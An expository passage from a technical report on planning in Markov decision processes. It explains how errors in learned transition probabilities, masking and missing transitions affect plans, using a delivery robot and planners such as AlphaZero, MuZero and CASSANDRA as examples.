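# Planning with exact rules and learned probabilities: how model errors reach the plan and how they are bounded

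## What a planner needs: states, moves, probabilities and rewards

In artificial intelligence and operations research, planning means choosing actions by working out their consequences beforehand. A planner is a procedure that does this with a model of the environment and picks the available action that comes out best in the model. A chess program plans with the rules of chess, which are exact and can be written down in full. A warehouse robot plans with a map and an estimate of how often its wheels slip, which comes from trials and will be off by some amount. Many planners outside board games have exact knowledge of which moves are legal (allowed by the environment) and what can follow each one, but only estimates of how often each outcome follows. This report is about how errors in those estimates affect the plan and how tightly their effects can be bounded.

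A small delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a site by a short route or a long one. In trials, the parcel arrived 9 out of 10 times by the short route and 340 out of 400 times by the long one. The site also has a 50-tile walkway, which the robot can cross with a small risk of falling on each tile, and a door that seldom opens, where it can wait. The robot's map is exact and includes every wall, tile and door, the possible moves from each place, and the conditions that end a delivery. The probabilities all come from trials.

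### Markov decision processes

A state describes everything that affects what happens next. For the robot, that means its position, whether it still has the parcel and, near the door, whether the door is open. An action is something the planner can choose in a state, such as driving one tile forward or waiting. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. For any one state and action, these chances add up to 1. A reward R(s, a) is a number that scores the immediate result of taking action a in state s. For example, a delivery might have a reward of 10 and each minute on the road a reward of −1.

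A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model made of these four things. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that one can always make this assumption hold by adding information to the state, at worst the whole history. If a half-empty battery slows the robot down, for example, its designers can add the charge to the state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) leaves P undefined for any action that a state does not offer. A planner with an exact map can therefore omit driving through a wall from its model, rather than include it as a move with a very low chance of success.

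A policy assigns an action, or sometimes a random mixture of actions, to each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward from that state onward, averaged over chance outcomes. Often all that matters is whether the parcel arrives. For such cases, Suilen and colleagues drop the rewards and set the value of every goal state to 1. The value of any other state is then the probability of reaching a goal state from it.

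The horizon, which is chosen separately, is the number of steps over which consequences count toward the total, so a delivery that must be finished in 20 moves has a horizon of 20. If a task has no fixed end, a plain sum of rewards can be infinite. MIT's lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes* give the example of a single state with a reward of 1 at every step. The usual remedy is to multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This can be read as a process that stops with probability 1 − γ at every step, so its expected lifetime is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 20 for γ = 0.95. Murphy notes that if each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 amounts to looking about two seconds ahead. A robot with that setting would give practically no weight to a fall half a minute away.

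### Computing the values

Most exact planning in an MDP rests on one calculation, the Bellman backup. For each action in a state, take the immediate reward and add the discounted values of the possible next states, each weighted by its probability. Then keep the total of the best action:

V(s) ← max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all next states s′. Value iteration starts with a guess for each state's value V, usually 0, and repeatedly applies this backup to every state.

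MIT describes an example small enough to work through by hand. A machine has three buttons, which wash, paint and eject an object, and a camera shows whether the object is dirty, clean or painted. Washing leaves the object clean with probability 0.9 and dirty otherwise. Painting a clean object leaves it painted with probability 0.8, clean with probability 0.1 and dirty with probability 0.1. Painting a dirty object does nothing. Ejecting ends the process and gives a reward of 10 if the object is painted and 0 otherwise. Each wash or coat of paint gives a reward of −3.

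Without discounting, the first sweep counts only immediate rewards, because all future values are 0. The best action everywhere is to eject, which earns 10 for a painted object and 0 for a clean or dirty one. In the second sweep, painting a clean object is worth −3 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 5, more than the 0 for ejecting it. Washing a dirty object is still worth −3, since a clean one had no value in the previous sweep. In the third sweep a clean object has value 5, so washing is worth −3 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.5 and becomes the best action for a dirty object. After many more sweeps the values settle at 10 for painted, about 5.83 for clean and 2.5 for dirty. The reward for a painted object moves back one step per sweep, and each step multiplies it by a probability that somebody had to supply. An error in the 0.8 moves back the same way, first into the value of a clean object and then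 into that of a dirty one.

As Murphy explains, when the discount factor γ is below 1, each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, 22 sweeps reduce that error to less than a tenth of its original size. The error here is the distance from the correct values for the model. Value iteration never compares the model with the world, so it converges just as well when the model's probabilities are wrong.

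Games like Go have too many states to sweep through, so Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) plans by simulated play instead. It dates from 2006, and Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that it seemed odd to researchers used to searching every move, because it samples moves and deliberately leaves some out. Starting from the current position, the program plays out many imagined games. In the part of the game tree already explored, it prefers moves with a high average result so far, plus a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. A common form of the bonus is c·√(log N(s) / N(s, a)), where N counts visits and c sets how much to explore. When the program reaches a new position, it adds it to the tree and plays on by some default rule, often at random, until the game ends. It then uses the result to update the running average of each tree move played in that game. Wu (2026), in *Is Monte Carlo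 Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?*, reduces the method to two operations, sampling a course of play and averaging what it returned. MCTS does not need the table of probabilities. As *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes, being able to simulate the next state is enough, and the search will run as readily on a simulator built from bad estimates as on a good one.

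### Chance and lack of data

If the machine fails to paint a clean object, the cause may be chance, since at a success rate of 0.8 about one attempt in five fails, however well anyone knows the machine. The estimate of 0.8 may also be wrong. Machine-learning researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) surveys attempts to make the distinction formal. In practice, more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car whose mass is known only to be between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. Weighing the car more accurately reduces the uncertainty about its mass, but the same push from the engine will still not produce exactly the same speed each time.

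Chance and ignorance often occur together. When a coin's bias is unknown, each flip involves both chance and ignorance of the odds. Flipping the coin many times removes the ignorance but not the chance. The same is true of learned transition probabilities. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual estimate for small environments, which is the number of times an action led to a given next state divided by the number of times the action was tried. An ordinary MDP stores this ratio but not the counts, so it represents a 0.9 from 10 trials and a 0.9 from 10,000 trials identically.

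Measuring the error in such an entry requires a distance between probability distributions. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each outcome. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 differ by 0.1 on heads and by 0.1 on tails, so their distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. This is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, so swapping the coins changes the chance of winning a bet on a single flip by at most 0.1. Some authors, including Luo and colleagues, leave out the half and use the sum itself, called the L1 distance, which is 0.2 for these coins.

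Nobody can directly measure how far the observed share of heads is from the coin's true probability, because only the flips are available. But the flips can give a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which is a result within a stated error, with at least a stated confidence. For example, the observed share of heads might be guaranteed to lie within 0.05 of the true probability with at least 95 per cent confidence. The 0.05 is the "approximately", and the 95 per cent is the "probably", which allows for the occasional unrepresentative run of flips. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, shows that 738 flips are enough for this guarantee whatever the coin's bias. Improving accuracy takes many more flips than improving confidence. By the same bound, halving the error to 0.025 takes 2,952 flips, whereas cutting the risk of an unrepresentative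 run from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent takes only 1,199.

Learning a whole MDP takes far more data than learning a coin's bias, but the bound has a similar form. Luo and colleagues quote one for R-MAX, an algorithm that builds a model of an environment as it explores. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of runs sufficient for an accurate model grows with the square of the number of states, in proportion to the number of actions, and with the cube of the required accuracy. It depends only logarithmically on the required confidence.

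### The short route or the long one

The delivery robot's designers have only 10 trials on the short route. They divide successes by trials and estimate the probability of delivery as 0.90 for the short route and 0.85 for the long one. These are point estimates, single best guesses with no margin of error. Each route counts as one action, and a delivered parcel has value 1 and a lost one value 0. The backup for the short route is then 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90, against 0.85 for the long route, so the planner chooses the short route. The calculation is correct, and the short route is the best policy in an MDP with these two numbers. But the choice depends entirely on the estimates, because the exact map allows both routes and either can end in a delivery or a loss.

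The 0.90 estimate rests on only 10 trials. One more failure would lower it to 9 in 11, about 0.82, and reverse the decision, while one more failure on the long route would only lower 0.850 to 0.848. A short route with a true success rate of 0.80 would produce 9 or more successes in 10 trials about 38 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.70 would do so about 15 per cent of the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the long route's record. If its true rate were 0.90, only about one in a thousand series of 400 trials would produce 340 or fewer successes.

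Suppose the short route's true success rate is 0.70 and the long route's is 0.85. By choosing the short route, the planner delivers 15 fewer parcels in every hundred, and its forecast stays at 0.90 until someone collects more data. Badings and colleagues write that optimal policies are usually highly sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, treat it as well documented that a policy can do far worse than planned when the probabilities behind it are wrong, and mention healthcare and vehicle routing as areas where this may matter. The robot's planner makes this error because the maximum in the Bellman backup compares only the estimates, 0.90 and 0.85, and not the 10 and 400 trials behind them. Confidence intervals would account for the number of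 trials, and a planner that judged each route by its lowest plausible success rate given those trials would take the long one.

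## What can be known exactly, and how planners join it to learned parts

Legal structure is everything that an environment's rules fix exactly. For the delivery robot, the map contains all of it. Legal structure has several parts, and a planner can have some without the others.

The rules determine which actions are available. At a corner, for example, the robot can drive north or east but not into the wall. The support of an action is the set of next states that have non-zero probability after it. When the robot drives forward on the walkway, it either reaches the next tile or falls, so the support has two members. The map lists both but not their probabilities. A deterministic update is a change that is certain to follow, such as the clock advancing by a minute. Its support has one member, with probability 1, so there is nothing to estimate. Many machines combine deterministic and uncertain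 changes. Engineers may know a drone's equations of motion exactly, for example, and still have to estimate the wind. End conditions determine when the task is over and how the outcome counts. For instance, a fall ends the delivery and the parcel is lost.

Sometimes the rules also make certain variables independent, like the rolls of two dice, so that the value of one does not change the probabilities of another. This greatly reduces the data needed. A full probability table for six yes-or-no variables needs 63 numbers, but only 6 if the variables are independent. However, designers assume independence far more often than they know it holds. Suppose a robot's wheels slip on 10 per cent of days and the door jams on 10 per cent. If the two are independent, both happen on 1 day in 100. If rain causes both, so that they always happen on the same days, both happen on 1 day in 10. Checking each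 variable separately would not reveal the difference.

### White, grey and black boxes

Researchers in formal verification, who try to prove that systems behave as specified, sort problems by how much of the model is known. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) define three settings. In a white box, every transition probability is known; in a grey box, only the support of each action (the set of states it can lead to) is known; and in a black box, even the support is unknown. In their coin example, a player who wants heads and knows each coin's bias picks the coin most likely to land heads and can state the chance of winning. A player who does not know the biases has to estimate them by tossing the coins. In the black box, the player does not even know how many sides the coin has.

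The delivery robot works in a grey box, since the map gives the possible outcomes and the trials give rough frequencies. In a black box, the possible outcomes are unknown too, and extra trials can't always make up for that. If you toss a coin until it lands heads, the probability of eventually succeeding is 1 if heads has any chance, however small, and 0 if it has none. After a thousand tails in a row, you still can't tell which is true. Kueffner and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, no finite sample can give a PAC guarantee about reaching a goal over an unlimited horizon.

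The usual further assumption is a lower bound, p_min, on every non-zero transition probability. If p_min is 0.01, 299 tries of an action will miss a given possible outcome less than 5 per cent of the time, so an outcome that has not appeared by then is probably impossible. Kueffner and colleagues describe how a black-box method can use part of its permitted risk of error to learn the support (the set of possible outcomes) in this way, then continue as a grey-box method. This procedure depends on someone choosing p_min, which cannot be learned from the data.

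How a planner gets its data is separate from how much of the structure it starts with. Some planners can try any action in any state, some can only play forward from the beginning, and some have only a fixed record of past runs. Each kind of access occurs with each of the three kinds of box.

The scale grades the information a planner has about the outcomes of actions. It assumes that the available actions are known, but planners built on neural networks do not always have that information throughout their calculations.

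### AlphaZero searches with the exact rules

DeepMind's program AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of each game but no examples of human play (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). These games have no dice, so each move has exactly one result and the game is a white box. AlphaZero uses learning because there is too little computing time to evaluate every position, not because it lacks facts about the game.

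The learned part is a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1, which estimates the result of the game. The planner is Monte Carlo tree search, with a simulator that applies the rules to produce each next position. The move probabilities help the planner decide which moves to try first. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the planner uses the network's value instead of a random playout. If the game is over at that position, the planner uses the score given by the rules. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move and chose moves with probability proportional to their visit counts. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the network to bring its values closer to the final result and its move probabilities closer to the visit counts.

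For chess, the output of AlphaZero's network has 4,672 entries, one for every way of lifting a piece from some square and moving it in some direction. Only 20 of these are legal in the opening position. AlphaZero sets the illegal entries to zero and rescales the rest so they add up to 1 again. It applies this step, called masking, at every position in the search tree.

As a result, every line of play in the tree could occur on a real board, and a checkmate found by the search is a real checkmate. The remaining errors are in the learned move preferences and the values of unfinished positions. Silver and colleagues suggest, without having tested it separately, that averaging makes these errors less harmful. In their account, errors in individual values tend to cancel over a large part of the tree, whereas conventional chess programs keep only the best reply at each step and so pass the largest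 errors up to the root. AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for the champion program Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 games.

Even here, the end conditions differed slightly from the games' own rules, because Silver and colleagues stopped chess and shogi games that ran past a maximum length and scored them as draws.

### MuZero learns its own simulator

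MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, searches without a simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaces the simulator with three learned functions. The first turns recent observations, such as board positions or video-game screens, into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a move and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and returns move preferences and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. After the first function encodes the observations, the search uses only hidden states.

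MuZero trains its model by feeding five consecutive moves from recorded play through the second function and adjusting all three functions together so that the predicted rewards, values and preferences match the record. A hidden state only has to support good predictions of those three quantities. It need not look like a board or contain enough information to redraw one.

An appendix to the MuZero paper lists the three places where AlphaZero's search used the rules and what replaced them:

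- **Next positions.** AlphaZero obtained them from a perfect simulator, and MuZero computes the next hidden state with its learned function.
- **Available moves.** AlphaZero masked illegal moves throughout the tree. MuZero masks them only at the root, the current real position, where it can ask the environment which moves are legal.
- **Ends of games.** AlphaZero stopped at a finished game and used the true score. MuZero gives finished games no special treatment, so its search can carry on past the end, and it always uses the network's value.

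The root mask ensures that MuZero never plays an illegal move in the real game, but nothing excludes illegal moves deeper in the search tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. The root mask helps the network learn this, since its move preferences are trained to match searches in which illegal moves received no visits. Legality inside the tree is therefore learned, and illegal moves get a very low preference but are not prohibited.

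When training MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues treated the end of a game as an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself. The network should then give the same value however many imaginary moves follow a checkmate. This depends on training, whereas in AlphaZero the rules of the game guarantee it.

MuZero depends a little on knowledge of the game rules, although the paper's abstract describes it as having none. The environment supplies the legal moves at the root, and for chess the designers extended the network's input to the last 100 board positions so that it could predict draws correctly. Under the rules of chess, 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move can lead to a draw, and these moves span 100 positions. AlphaZero received a count of these moves as an input. MuZero did not, but its designers used their knowledge of the rule to decide how much history to include.

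In Go, MuZero planned without a simulator and still slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength. It also kept up with a perfect model when both searched for 10 seconds a move, although its training had used about 0.1 seconds. On Atari games, longer search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attributed to a less accurate model. Guei, Ju and colleagues later measured such errors directly in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) and found that they grow as the model predicts further ahead, more in Atari games than in board games.

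### Learned chance outcomes

MuZero's second function returns one next state for each move, which suits chess but not a game with dice. In 2048, a player slides tiles on a four-by-four grid, and after each slide a new tile, a 2 or a 4, appears in a random empty cell. A search with only one successor per slide cannot plan a different reply for each cell where the new tile might appear.

Stochastic MuZero divides each transition into two steps. Schrittwieser's post *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022) uses backgammon as an example. A player's move leads with certainty to an afterstate, the board after the move but before the next dice roll. A chance outcome then leads from the afterstate to the next state. The search tree therefore alternates between decision nodes, where the planner picks a move much as MuZero does, and chance nodes, where it samples an outcome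 from learned probabilities. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) applies the same division in Stochastic AlphaZero.

The model has to learn the chance outcomes from observations. During training, an extra network assigns each observation that follows an afterstate one code from a fixed list, and the model learns to predict how likely each code is at each afterstate. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, by Ozair, Li and colleagues, had already planned over discrete codes of this kind. People choose the length of the list. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) gives 32 codes for all the experiments. *LightZero* (2023), a toolkit for comparing such planners, sets the number for the game 2048 by multiplying the 16 cells by the 2 possible values of a new tile, which also gives 32. That count comes from the rules of the game, although the model is still supposed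 to learn the outcomes themselves.

The pseudocode masks illegal moves at the root, as in MuZero, but has no mask for chance outcomes. If the model gives an impossible outcome a probability of 0.02, the search will follow it in about one visit in fifty. Only training keeps the probabilities of impossible outcomes low, and in the games tested it worked well. Schrittwieser's post reports that in backgammon the learned distribution covered 21 outcomes, which is the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and that in Go it collapsed to a single outcome. These are the right numbers of outcomes, but an accurate model also needs the right probabilities, which in backgammon are 1 in 36 for a double such as 3–3 and 1 in 18 for any other roll.

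In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat GNU Backgammon at its Grandmaster setting while searching far fewer positions than the several million that GNU Backgammon examines for a move. In 2048, it did much better than MuZero. Schrittwieser describes it as superior to earlier 2048 programs that had the exact simulator. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022), however, describes Stochastic MuZero's average score of about 510,000 points as comparable to those of other learning algorithms.

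### CASSANDRA writes the rules as code and learns the rest

Businesses have no rulebook like that of chess, but parts of their behaviour are still exact. Buying an oven reduces the bank balance by the price of the oven, while its effect on sales is uncertain. Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *CASSANDRA*, built a planner's model around this division. If d stands for the deterministic variables and x for the ones subject to chance, the transition probability splits into two factors:

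P(d′, x′ | d, x, a) = P(d′ | d, x, a) · P(x′ | d, d′, x, a)

The first factor is a program that returns a single d′ for any state and action, and the model assigns that d′ probability 1. The second factor is a Bayesian network. It consists of a diagram showing which variables directly influence which others, and a learned probability distribution for each variable given the ones that influence it.

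GPT-4.1-mini, a language model, writes the program from a description of the environment. It writes separate functions for the effects of each action, for changes that happen regardless of the action (such as paying salaries), and for the preconditions that determine whether an action is available. CASSANDRA then compares the program's predictions with recorded transitions. When a prediction is wrong, the language model proposes three changes, each adding, removing or replacing one function. CASSANDRA keeps the best of them only if it also improves predictions on a separate set of 300 transitions, because a change that corrects one prediction may make others wrong.

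The language model suggests which variables in the diagram influence which others. A random search then alters the links, favouring diagrams that fit the data, have few links and are rated plausible by the language model. Small neural networks supply the distributions. In effect, the method learns which variables are independent as well as their probabilities.

Lymperopoulos and colleagues tested this in two simulated businesses, a coffee shop and a theme park. To see how much the diagram mattered, they compared their method with versions that predicted each chance variable independently, linked the variables in a chain in random order, or searched for a diagram without the language model's help. The theme-park figures are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

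| How the model links the chance variables | Coffee shop: money after 50 days | Theme park: runs that avoid bankruptcy for 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram found with the language model's help | 9,951 ± 820 | 95% ± 5% |
| Independent variables | 4,853 ± 3,689 | 29% ± 14% |
| Chain in random order | 988 ± 698 | 47% ± 16% |
| Diagram found without the language model | 1,670 ± 1,475 | not reported |

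The coffee-shop experiment is close to a pure test of joining exact rules to learned probabilities, because the planner used the true simulator for all deterministic effects. The four versions predicted individual variables about equally well. The typical error in the money forecast was 128.8 for the full method and 126.1 for the independent version, yet the full method earned about twice as much because it captured how the variables moved together. Satisfied customers bring in more customers on the same day, a link that the search discovered and the description did not state. A model without that link can still forecast an average day correctly, but it omits the benefit of keeping customers satisfied. Poorly guessed links were not reliably better than none, since the random chain did worse than the independent version in the coffee shop and, if anything, better in the theme park.

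In the theme park, the planner also relied on learned rules, which were not exact. Lymperopoulos and colleagues report that the finished program judged correctly whether an action was available 94.5 per cent of the time, up from 85.9 per cent for the first draft. Hand-written filters gave the planner some protection from these errors by removing impossible prices and building sites before the search began. The formula for how exciting the whole park is is deterministic, but the documentation omits it, so a planner has to estimate it. A rival method that also wrote code failed to recover the formula from examples.

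The comparison with WALL-E, another method, in which a language model predicts each next state directly, is less informative. Only 27 per cent of WALL-E's tree-search runs survived, but its predictions were so slow that it had 2 rounds of search per decision, compared with 90 for CASSANDRA. The same research group also built the theme-park simulator. In both businesses, CASSANDRA was told in advance which variables were deterministic, so it remains to be seen how well the method would work if it had to identify them itself.

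### What masking does to the error

About 12 per cent of the values CASSANDRA predicted for the theme park's chance variables were outside their expected range. Errors of this type are the easiest to repair when the rules are known, because a planner can delete the impossible outcomes and rescale the probabilities of the rest, as AlphaZero does with illegal moves.

Suppose a network gives three outcomes of an action the probabilities 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10. The rules exclude the third, and the other two are actually equally likely. The total variation distance between the network's distribution and the true one is ½ × (0.04 + 0.14 + 0.10) = 0.14. Masking removes the third outcome and divides the other probabilities by 0.90, which gives 0.60 and 0.40. The distance falls to ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. The ratio between the first two outcomes is still 3 to 2 instead of 1 to 1, because masking doesn't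 change the ratios between legal outcomes. Only better estimates can correct those.

With the correct support, masking never increases the total variation distance between the true distribution p and the network's distribution q. Masking replaces q(x) with q(x)/Z for each legal outcome x, and with 0 for each illegal one. Here Z is the total probability that q gives to the legal outcomes, which must be more than zero.

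1. Both distributions add up to 1, so the total amount by which q is too high on some outcomes equals the total amount by which it is too low on others. The total variation distance is half the sum of the two, and therefore equals the total shortfall: the sum of p(x) − q(x) over the outcomes where q is too low.
2. Illegal outcomes have p(x) = 0, so q cannot be too low there. Every shortfall belongs to a legal outcome.
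3. Z is at most 1, so dividing by it raises the probability of a legal outcome or leaves it unchanged. No shortfall grows and no new one appears, so their sum cannot increase.

In the example, only the second outcome has a shortfall, which shrinks from 0.14 to 0.10. If the network had given that outcome a probability of 0, masking would not have helped, because 0 divided by 0.90 is still 0.

The proof covers only the total error, so masking can still increase the error in a single probability. If the first outcome is a delivered parcel and the other two have no value, masking moves the planner's forecast of success from 0.54 to 0.60 when the true probability is 0.50. The error in that forecast rises from 0.04 to 0.10, even though the largest error that any event could have falls from 0.14 to 0.10. Masking is still the better choice when the direction of the errors isn't known in advance,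 but it does not guarantee a better forecast for every task.

### When the mask is wrong

A mask can be too loose or too tight, and which is worse depends on whether it applies to actions or to outcomes.

For actions, a loose mask, which allows some impossible actions, harms the forecast more than one that is too strict. If the robot's map shows a gate where there is a wall, the planner may choose a route that depends on the gate. The Bellman backup takes the action with the highest estimated value, so the false gate enters the plan whenever it appears to give the best route. If the map leaves out a real gate, the robot may take a longer route, but it can carry out the plan, and the forecast for that plan is as good as its probabilities. CASSANDRA's preconditions can wrongly allow an action or wrongly forbid one, and its procedure for correcting the program treats these as separate types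 of error.

For outcomes, by contrast, deleting a possible one is the more harmful error. A mask that lets through an impossible outcome is less useful, but it deletes nothing that can happen, so the proof above still holds and the distance from the truth cannot increase. A mask that deletes a possible outcome can make a good estimate worse. Suppose the network's output is again 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10, but the third outcome is a fall that can happen, and the true probabilities are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. Before masking, the distance from the truth is 0.04. A mask that wrongly excludes the fall again produces 0.60 and 0.40, which raises the distance to 0.10.

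More trials would not reduce this error. With unlimited data the network would output exactly 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the mask would turn this into about 0.56, 0.44 and 0, which is still 0.10 from the true probabilities. The error is always at least the true probability of the outcome that the mask deletes.

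## Why a missing transition is a different error from a wrong probability

When a mask deletes a rare outcome, the error in the probabilities can be tiny, but for goals without a time limit, the resulting error in value can be the largest possible. Changing a transition probability from zero to any positive number can change the chance of eventually reaching the goal from 0 to 1.

### The door that seldom opens

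The door opens with probability 0.001 each time the delivery robot tries it, independently of earlier tries, and the robot can retry forever. The probability that the door is still shut after n tries is 0.999^n, which tends to 0, so the robot eventually gets through with probability 1. If the model lacks the transition in which the door opens, every try leaves the robot where it was, and the probability of getting through is 0. The two models differ by only 0.001 in total variation distance on a single try, but by 1 in the probability of eventually getting through.

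Unlike a missing transition, a wrong probability with an error of the same size leaves the forecast of eventual success correct. If the model puts the chance of success on each try at 0.002 instead of 0.001, it forecasts an average wait of 500 tries when the true average is 1,000, but it still gives eventual success a probability of 1.

Designers who had no map and relied on trials could easily miss the transition, because a door that opens with probability 0.001 stays shut through a thousand tries 37 per cent of the time. Counting then gives 0 in 1,000, which is within 0.001 of the true probability but wrongly implies that the robot can never get through.

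*On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Winkler, Junges and colleagues, 2019) gives the exact conditions under which the chance of reaching the goal can jump in a Markov chain, which is an MDP with only one action in each state, as when the policy is fixed. As long as no transition's probability falls to zero, this chance changes continuously, so small enough errors have small effects. When a probability reaches zero, the chance of reaching the goal can suddenly drop but not suddenly rise. The drop can happen only if the chain can return to an earlier state, as when waiting at the door, because only such a loop gives an unlikely transition unlimited opportunities to occur.

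If the state is one to avoid, leaving out the transition to it makes the plan look perfectly safe. Suppose the robot patrols the walkway forever, with a one-in-a-million risk of falling at each tile. It will eventually fall with probability 1, but a model without that transition gives a probability of 0. In the door example, the omission makes the plan look hopeless instead.

Small probability errors can still do harm when the model has the right support. Suppose each try at some other door opens it with probability 0.0002 and sets off an alarm that ends the delivery with probability 0.0001. If the robot keeps trying, it gets through with probability 0.0002 / (0.0002 + 0.0001), or about 0.67. If the model puts both chances at 0.0001, the forecast falls to 0.5. An error of 0.0001 in one transition probability therefore lowers the forecast by about 0.17. More data will steadily reduce this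 error, but it can't bring the same gradual improvement while the model leaves out a transition altogether.

The jump can also change which action is best. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) describes a two-state example in which the goal is a high average reward over an unlimited run. One action leads to the better state with probability ε. For every positive ε, the best policy uses that action and averages 1 per step, but at ε = 0 the best policy uses a different action and averages ½.

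Planning software reflects this difference. As Suilen and colleagues describe, a solver for reachability goals examines the graph of possible transitions and fixes the values of some states at 0 or 1 before it starts value iteration. In that graph, a transition with probability 0.0001 counts the same as one with probability 0.9. Solvers skip this step for discounted rewards. Methods that plan for many possible models at once often require all the models to have the same possible transitions, or the same support. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses that condition to prove that the value is continuous and that a best policy exists.

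### What discounting and deadlines change

If the robot has only H tries, the door is worth 1 − 0.999^H. With a discount factor γ, a reward of 1 for getting through, and a chance p of the door opening on each try, its value satisfies V = p + (1 − p)·γ·V, so V = p / (1 − γ(1 − p)). For p = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.09. A model without the transition gives the door a value of 0 in every case, so leaving the transition out loses all of this value.

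| How far ahead consequences count | Cost of omitting the door's transition |
|---|---|
| 20 tries | 0.02 |
| 100 tries | 0.10 |
| 1,000 tries | 0.63 |
| 5,000 tries | 0.99 |
| No limit, γ = 0.99 | 0.09 |
| No limit, γ = 0.9999 | 0.91 |
| No limit, no discount | 1 |

The loss is at most p times the horizon. This bound is p·H for a deadline and p / (1 − γ) for a discount. Both approach zero as p does, so the loss does not jump at p = 0. But the bound is useful only while the horizon is short compared with 1/p, which is 1,000 tries for this door.

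Discounting softens the jump by changing the task. Suppose the long route delivers the parcel with probability 0.85 after 30 steps. Without a discount, waiting at the door is better, with a value of 1 against 0.85. With γ = 0.99, the long route is worth 0.85 × 0.99^30, or about 0.63, while waiting at the door is worth only 0.09. Which plan is right depends on whether delivery time matters.

### An escape that does not exist

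A model can also contain a transition that the world lacks. Suppose one room has a door that locks behind the robot and never opens again. The designers estimate the chance of escape with add-one smoothing, a standard technique that adds one imaginary observation of every outcome so that no estimate is zero. After 9,998 failed tries, the estimate is (0 + 1) / (9,998 + 2) = 0.0001. According to the model, a robot that can retry forever will escape with probability 1, but the true probability is 0. If the parcel's destination lies beyond that room, the planner will choose the route through it over the long route, which succeeds with probability 0.85.

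More trials reduce the error in the estimate but not the error in the value. After about a million failures, the estimate has fallen to 0.000001, but the forecast probability of escape is still 1. Neural networks can produce the same error because many end in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities and, apart from rounding, never outputs exactly zero.

*The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) makes the same point about a different kind of smoothing, in which researchers add small random changes to a problem to study how long an algorithm typically takes. If they also change the zero probabilities, every state can lead directly to every other, which changes the reachability problem.

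When the support is known, designers can smooth safely by adding probability only to outcomes that the rules allow. The software for *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) does something similar when it computes how reliably a learner can reach each part of a game. It keeps the probability of every transition in the known support at 0.00001 or more, so that none disappears, and leaves impossible transitions at zero.

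Learning algorithms that explore optimistically have particular trouble with states they cannot reach. One of them, UCRL, plans with the most favourable model consistent with its data. Fruit and colleagues point out that it therefore gives unseen states a high reward and a positive probability of being reached, and so keeps trying to reach them. They tested it on a simulated taxi whose states were all 500 combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination, 100 of which can never occur. With those 100 states in the model, UCRL's regret, its total shortfall against the best policy, kept growing in proportion to time.

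Fruit and colleagues' own algorithm, TUCRL, did learn in this setting. It rules out transitions from an action to unseen states once it has tried the action more than about √(t / SA) times, where t is the number of steps so far, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With 100 state-action pairs and a million steps, that is about 100 tries. The threshold rises with time, so TUCRL periodically allows these transitions again in case they are possible. When they removed the impossible states, TUCRL did about as well as UCRL. In the taxi runs they used confidence intervals a hundred times narrower than their theory requires, so the results illustrate the effect more than they test the proven bounds.

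TUCRL's repeated checks add to its regret, and Fruit and colleagues prove that some added regret is unavoidable. No algorithm can find a rare transition in a reasonable time whenever one exists and also keep its regret logarithmic when none does.

### Why finite data cannot settle the question

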